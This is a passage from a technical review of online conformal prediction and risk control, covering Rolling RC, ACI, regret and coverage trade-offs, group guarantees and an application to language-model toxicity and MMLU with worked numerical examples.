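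The test also gave the method depth data that a car with only a camera could not supply. After every frame, the method received the true depth of the whole image, although some of these depths were estimates because an algorithm had filled gaps in KITTI's depth maps. Before each prediction, it also received the true depth of 200 random pixels. It needed these because networks like LeReS give depth only up to an unknown scale and shift, which the 200 pixels determine. A car with a depth sensor that is slower or sparser than its camera might supply such data.

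Compared with plain θ, exponential stretching made coverage here more even across pixels and kept coverage of the centre steadier over time, but it made the intervals wider. On the time series, error-adaptive stretching had improved both width and streaks. The best stretching function seems to depend on the task, so a user would have to compare different functions on past data.

The depth test is the paper's main evidence that Rolling RC works for a loss that ACI cannot handle. None of the experiments controls the false negative rate or the F1 score.

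### When one risk has slack

The surplus image coverage has a side effect that builds up over time. With a target of 20% and an actual miscoverage of about 14%, the parameter for image miscoverage changes by

γ(0.14 − 0.20) = −0.06γ

per frame on average. The intervals don't shrink, because the centre's parameter is now the larger one and determines the width. But the image parameter keeps falling, and over the 2,000 test frames it would fall by 120γ.

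This matters if conditions change and image miscoverage becomes the harder target to meet. Suppose the two parameters start equal and drift apart in this way for 2,000 frames. Then the car enters a tunnel, and miscoverage at the current width jumps to 30%, while the rate of centre failures stays at 10%. The image parameter rises by 0.1γ per frame, so it takes 1,200 frames, or two minutes at ten frames per second, to catch up with the centre's parameter, and the intervals don't begin to widen until it does. A larger γ doesn't help, because it speeds up the fall as much as the recovery.

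Theorem 3.2 is not violated at any point. Average miscoverage over the 3,200 frames is

(2,000 × 0.14 + 1,200 × 0.30) / 3,200 = 0.20,

exactly the permitted level. The good frames before the tunnel have offset the bad ones inside it.

A simple remedy is to stop each parameter from falling below a fixed floor, set a little under its usual range. The upper bound in Theorem 3.2 still holds, because its proof only requires each parameter to be at least as high as the updates alone would make it, and a floor can't make it lower. The system would then react sooner, but it would have more surplus coverage over the long run.

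Drift is a bigger problem under another rule that Feldman and colleagues propose, which averages the two values of φ(θ) instead of taking the larger. As the image parameter falls, the centre's parameter has to keep rising to hold the width steady, and it rises only while centre failures are above their 10% target. With equal step sizes, interpolating between the two rows of the table suggests that the system would settle at about 16% image miscoverage and 14% centre failures. The theorem rules this out only once the centre's parameter reaches its upper limit, which would take more than five million frames with a limit of 9,999 and γ = 0.05.

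In the January 2023 preprint, Feldman and colleagues found that the two rules performed similarly over 2,000 frames. They tuned the two step sizes separately. A smaller step size for image miscoverage would slow the drift and keep centre failures closer to 10%.

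## What the guarantee is worth in a deployed system

Feldman and colleagues present Rolling RC as a safeguard for models in high-stakes use. It assumes nothing about how the data shift, works with any model, and adds almost no computation. But the system around it has to supply the true outcome after each prediction, a loss computable from that outcome, and a fallback output that is always safe enough.

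### What the method needs

Outcomes are easy to obtain in electricity forecasting, where the meter reading arrives within the hour. In other systems, the outcome is observed only when the prediction set contains it. For example, an online shop that shows a customer ten products can tell which one the customer wanted only if it was among the ten. This can be enough for plain coverage, because the update depends only on whether the set contained the outcome. But error-adaptive stretching also requires the distance from the outcome to the interval, and computing the share of true labels left out of a set requires observing the missing labels.

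*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) studies this kind of feedback for coverage, on streams that an adversary may control. Its algorithm picks a threshold at random from a fixed list at each step, favouring those that have done well. If the outcome is revealed, the algorithm can determine which other thresholds would also have covered it. If not, it can still infer that every smaller set would have missed too. With high probability, the miscoverage rate exceeds the target by at most an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows.

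The fallback is usually the full set, whose loss must be below the target. For a classifier this is the list of all labels, and for the car it is an interval from zero to the largest possible distance. Such an output counts as a success under Theorem 3.1, so the deployed system needs a safe response to it, such as braking or passing the case to a person.

### A permanent shift

Suppose a system targets 10% miscoverage with γ = 0.05 and no stretching. One day the outcomes shift permanently, and the intervals must extend 9 units further to reach them. Each miss raises θ by 0.045, so θ takes about 200 consecutive misses to catch up, unless the model adapts first. That is 180 more misses than the target rate allows over 200 steps.

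Rolling RC never makes up for them. Once the intervals are wide enough, the system goes back to missing 10% of outcomes, and the excess is merely diluted. Miscoverage T steps after the shift is about

0.1 + 180/T,

which is still 20% after 1,800 steps and takes 18,000 steps to fall to 11%. With exponential stretching and θ starting at 0, miscoverage after 1,800 steps would be only 12.6%.

The excess would disappear from the average only if the shift reversed. The intervals would then be 9 units too wide at each end, and since each hit lowers θ by 0.005, they would take 1,800 steps to shrink back. Those 1,800 hits would exactly cancel the 180 surplus misses and bring the long-run average to 10%, but the intervals would have failed 200 times in a row and then been too wide to be much use for a long time.

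Late outcomes make this worse. If each outcome arrives 50 steps after its prediction, θ doesn't start to rise until 50 misses have happened, so the system misses 250 times. θ then overshoots by 2.25 units, because the outcomes of the last 50 misses haven't arrived when the intervals reach the right width.

### Meeting the target without looking at the data

A more basic objection is that an algorithm can meet the long-run target without learning anything. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*. Over 1,000 steps with a 90% coverage target, an algorithm reports the largest possible set 900 times and the smallest possible set 100 times. The largest set always contains the outcome and the smallest never does, so coverage is 90% whatever the data. Spacing the small sets evenly keeps coverage near 90%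 throughout the stream.

This algorithm ignores the data, but its coverage is within 1/T of the target. For ACI with a fixed step size η and thresholds between 0 and D, the bound is 1 + D/η times as large, which is 21 times for D = 1 and η = 0.05, so ACI is worse by this measure alone.

Rolling RC can satisfy the conditions of Theorem 3.1 even if it only ever returns everything or nothing. Let f return everything when θ is at least 0 and nothing when θ is negative. This f meets the conditions with m = M = 0, and for a 10% miscoverage target the system will return everything about 90% of the time. The worst-case gap is then 2/T, compared with 12/T for the photograph example, because θ stays within a much narrower range.

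The theorem holds even for this f, which nobody would choose, so it cannot be the reason to expect useful sets. That reason has to come from a further theorem or from experiments like those of Feldman and colleagues, who measured the width of their intervals and the length of their streaks of misses as well as coverage.

### Regret bounds

Bhatnagar and colleagues use regret for this purpose. Regret is an algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Their loss is the pinball loss from quantile regression, applied to the threshold that sets the size of the prediction set. With a 90% target, the loss is 0.9 for each unit the threshold is too low and 0.1 for each unit it is too high.

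Suppose the right threshold is D/2 at every step, so that a fixed threshold of D/2 has no loss. The data-free algorithm loses 0.05D on nine steps in ten and 0.45D on the tenth, an average of 0.09D that never shrinks. ACI with a well-chosen step size has total regret of at most order D√T, so its average regret tends to zero. Requiring low regret therefore rules out the data-free algorithm.

The same reasoning extends to Rolling RC when the loss never rises with θ. Rolling RC is gradient descent on the function whose slope at θ is r minus the loss at θ, and this condition makes the function convex, so the standard regret bound for gradient descent applies. For miscoverage, the function is the pinball loss. If the loss can rise with θ, the function may not be convex and the argument fails.

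Low regret does not guarantee coverage, however. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, show this with an example that has a 50% coverage target. The right threshold alternates between 0.5 and 1, while the algorithm's threshold alternates between 0.4 and 0.9. It is always 0.1 too low, so the algorithm's pinball loss is 0.05 per step. The best fixed threshold has an average loss of 0.125, so the algorithm has negative regret, yet it never covers an outcome. (The paper prints both losses at twice these values, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The three also prove that low regret does imply correct coverage if the data are independent draws from one reasonably smooth distribution and the algorithm chooses its threshold without looking at the input. A fixed distribution isn't enough if the threshold depends on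 the input.

A stronger requirement, low swap regret, closes the gap. It means having low regret separately on the steps that use each threshold value. Ramalingam and colleagues show that, under a similar smoothness condition, this is equivalent to having the right coverage at each threshold value. The data-free algorithm fails this requirement because it covers everything at one threshold and nothing at the other.

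Bhatnagar and colleagues strengthen the regret guarantee differently, by bounding regret over every stretch of time. If the right threshold is 1 for half the stream and 100 for the other half, an algorithm should do well in each half, not just match a single compromise threshold. Their method starts a new learner at every step, gives each a limited lifetime, and weights the active learners by performance. Its regret over any stretch of k steps is at most 15D√(k(ln T + 1)). In their experiments on time series and corrupted images, it had better local coverage and smaller sets than earlier methods. The bound is loose, though. On a stream of 10,000 steps, it is uninformative for stretches shorter than about 2,800 steps, because the pinball loss cannot exceed about 0.9D per step.

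### Tuned and decaying step sizes

Feldman and colleagues name the fixed step size as a limitation of Rolling RC and suggest borrowing from methods that tune it automatically. One of these, by Gibbs and Candès, runs several copies of ACI with different step sizes and continually adjusts their weights. After the permanent shift above, a copy with γ = 0.5 would need 20 misses to catch up instead of 200, and the method could give that copy more weight until the adjustment was complete. The method achieves low regret over intervals of a length fixed in advance but, according to Yang and colleagues, introduces some bias in long-run coverage.

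In 2024, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates instead used step sizes that shrink over time. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) restates their results for the step size c/t^(1−β), where β is between 0 and 1. For bounded conformity scores, the coverage gap on any stream shrinks at least as fast as T^(−β). If β is below 1/2 and the data are independent draws from one distribution, the threshold also converges to the right value, under mild conditions on the scores. The coverage at each step then approaches the target, whereas with a fixed step size it keeps fluctuating.

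The drawback is that the threshold adapts slowly to a late shift. With β = 0.4, c = 1 and a 10% miscoverage target, raising the threshold by 0.2 takes about 56 misses if the shift comes at step 10,000 and about 885 if it comes at step 1,000,000. With a fixed step size of 0.05, it takes five.

### The cost of enforcing long-run coverage

Gui and colleagues ask how much of this trade-off is unavoidable. They require the coverage gap to be at most κT^(−β) on every data stream, for some constant κ, and then ask how much performance the algorithm must give up when the data are in fact independent draws from one distribution. They compare the algorithm with an oracle that knows the distribution and always reports sets with exactly the right coverage. They measure the shortfall as the expected number of steps on which the outcome falls in the algorithm's set or the oracle's, but not both.

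They prove that the lowest achievable worst-case cost is of order T^max(1/2, β). For β up to 1/2, this is √T, which an algorithm would incur anyway in learning the distribution. For larger β, the cost grows as T^β, and most of it comes from the constraint.

Even an oracle that reports perfect sets will miss more or less often than expected by chance. Over 10,000 steps with a 10% miscoverage target, its number of misses has a standard deviation of 30. A constraint with β = 1 and κ = 5 allows the algorithm's total to differ from 1,000 by at most 5. To stay that close, the algorithm has to keep compensating for chance by reporting sets that are too large after a few chance misses and too small after a run of hits.

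Rolling RC with a fixed step size has a 1/T guarantee, so for coverage it has β = 1, the least favorable value. In the worst case, a fixed fraction of its sets will disagree with the oracle's however long it runs, even if the data never shift. A smaller step size can reduce that fraction because it raises κ, which loosens the constraint.

ACI with decaying steps does better, but it accumulates on the order of T^((1+β)/2) disagreements, which is above the minimum for every β between 0 and 1. Gui and colleagues reach the minimum with a much simpler method, which runs ordinary split conformal prediction on all past scores and counts the misses. If one more miss would break the constraint, the method reports the set of all possible outcomes, and if one more hit would break it, the method reports the empty set. Otherwise it reports the conformal set unchanged. In simulations over 250,000 steps,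 this method accumulated fewer disagreements than ACI under the same constraint for β = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

This is an elegant solution for data that probably don't shift. If the data do shift, the method can end up close to the data-free algorithm. With β = 0.4 and κ = 0.5, it allows about 125 surplus misses by step 10,000. Split conformal prediction adjusts slowly after a lasting shift because it gives old scores the same weight as new ones, so it could use up this allowance, and the method would then report every possible outcome on most steps. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative under drift.

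In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) instead give up a guarantee that holds for every stream. They assume that observations are independent but that their distribution may jump or drift. Their method tests for a change and updates its calibration data when it finds one. For models trained on separate data, its coverage at each step is as close to the target as any method can achieve, up to a logarithmic factor. Independence is a strong assumption for many time series, such as hourly electricity demand, where each value depends on the last. But where it is roughly true, coverage near the target at each step is closer to what a user wants than coverage that is correct only on average.

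### Groups that the average hides

An average over time is also an average over the people the system serves. If a hospital's system misses 5% of outcomes for 90% of patients and 55% for the other 10%, its overall miscoverage is 10%.

Ramalingam and colleagues extend ACI to this problem. Their method keeps one parameter for each group that the user names in advance, and groups may overlap. The threshold for a new patient is the sum of the parameters for that patient's groups. After a miss, the parameters of those groups rise by 0.9η, for a 90% target, and after a hit they fall by 0.1η. The coverage gap for a group with n members so far is at most

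(largest parameter in absolute value) / (ηn).

The parameters grow no faster than √T, so the gap shrinks to zero for any group that makes up a steady share of the stream.

The guarantee may take a long time to become useful. With ten groups and η = 0.05, the bound on coverage error for a group that makes up a tenth of the stream is 21 percentage points after 100,000 steps and still 6.6 points after a million. In experiments, the parameters stayed much smaller than the bound allows, and the method reached its target faster than an earlier algorithm with stronger guarantees. Ramalingam and colleagues conjecture that a much better bound holds when each person is either in a group or not, but they could not prove it. The result applies only to coverage, so it does not provide group guarantees for other losses.

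### Single decisions and rare severe losses

The guarantee for Rolling RC holds on every run, but it covers only the average loss. In the brain-scan example, omitting "stroke" has a loss of 100. If the target is 0.1, one missed stroke in 1,000 scans, with no other losses, is exactly on target. The classifier becomes more cautious only after the miss, which raises θ by about 5 when γ = 0.05, and θ then takes about 1,000 scans to return to its previous value.

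A user can control severe failures as a separate risk, as the depth test did with failures at the centre of the image. But for a failure that should happen once in 10,000 scans, the system needs many thousands of outcomes before its parameter is informative.

Some systems need assurance about each new decision rule before using it. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that learns from the results of its actions and, in rounds, updates its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. An earlier method keeps the expected risk of each new policy below a target. If the target is above 0.1, that method allows a procedure that picks a harmless policy 90% of the time and a policy that always fails the other 10%, because the expected risk is 0.1. Guo and colleagues aim to keep the probability of choosing a policy whose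 risk is above the target to at most δ, say 5%.

Their method estimates the risk of every candidate policy from past losses, reweighted because the data came from older policies. It then estimates how far the worst of these estimates might fall below the true risk, and adds that margin to all of them. Only candidates that still meet the target are eligible. Because the margin is meant to cover the largest underestimate, it protects against choosing a policy that only looks safe by luck, and the loss need not fall steadily as the policy becomes more cautious. In tests on bandit problems, question answering and the filtering of medical claims, the method kept risk at the target level.

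The guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds. It also assumes that the situations the agent faces are independent draws from one distribution and that a safe fallback policy is available. The method allows the data to shift because of the agent's own behaviour but not because the world changes, so it could not replace Rolling RC on a stream with arbitrary shifts. Because the guarantee limits only the expected loss, a policy can satisfy it and still carry a small chance of disaster.

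### An application to language models

*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies ACI's update to language models whose users change what they ask about. Before each reply, the system sets a threshold that the reply's risk score should exceed only 10% of the time. If the threshold is above 0.5, the system intervenes, for example by declining to answer or asking a person to review the reply. The system calculates the threshold from past risk scores, giving more weight to scores from prompts similar to the current one. When the prompt is unlike any earlier one, the system relies more on the most recent scores.

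In one test, GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts, and a toxicity classifier scored the results. Opoku and Banahene divided the prompts into four bands by toxicity and presented the bands in each of the 24 possible orders, so the risk changed abruptly three times per order. They measured how often the score exceeded the threshold in the first 150 steps after each change.

| Method | Scores above the threshold after a change |
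|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 14.4% |
| Recent scores, no online update | 11.4% |
| ACI, short window of past scores | 10.0% |
| ACI, longest window tested | 9.3% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.5% |

Replacing the fixed threshold with one based on recent scores already gives more than half of the improvement. Of PromptShift-CRC's own components, the online update matters most, and removing it raises the figure from 9.5% to 11.2%. Opoku and Banahene acknowledge that weighting by similarity adds little, and they report that Gibbs and Candès's method for tuning the step size matched or beat theirs in most settings. They claim PromptShift-CRC's advantage is that it performs like a middling choice of window without anyone having to choose one.

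A second test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that answered 60.5% of them correctly. The risk was one minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Every online method met the 10% target by intervening on at least 99.9% of questions, so the model was hardly ever allowed to answer. Because the model got so many answers wrong, a threshold that only 10% of scores exceed has to be close to 1. A stronger model would need far fewer interventions.

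The feedback in these tests came from the answer key and the toxicity classifier. A deployed assistant has no answer key, so for factual questions it would need people or another system to check its replies. A classifier can score every reply automatically, but the guarantee then applies to the classifier's scores, so a toxic reply that the classifier rates as harmless never counts as a violation.
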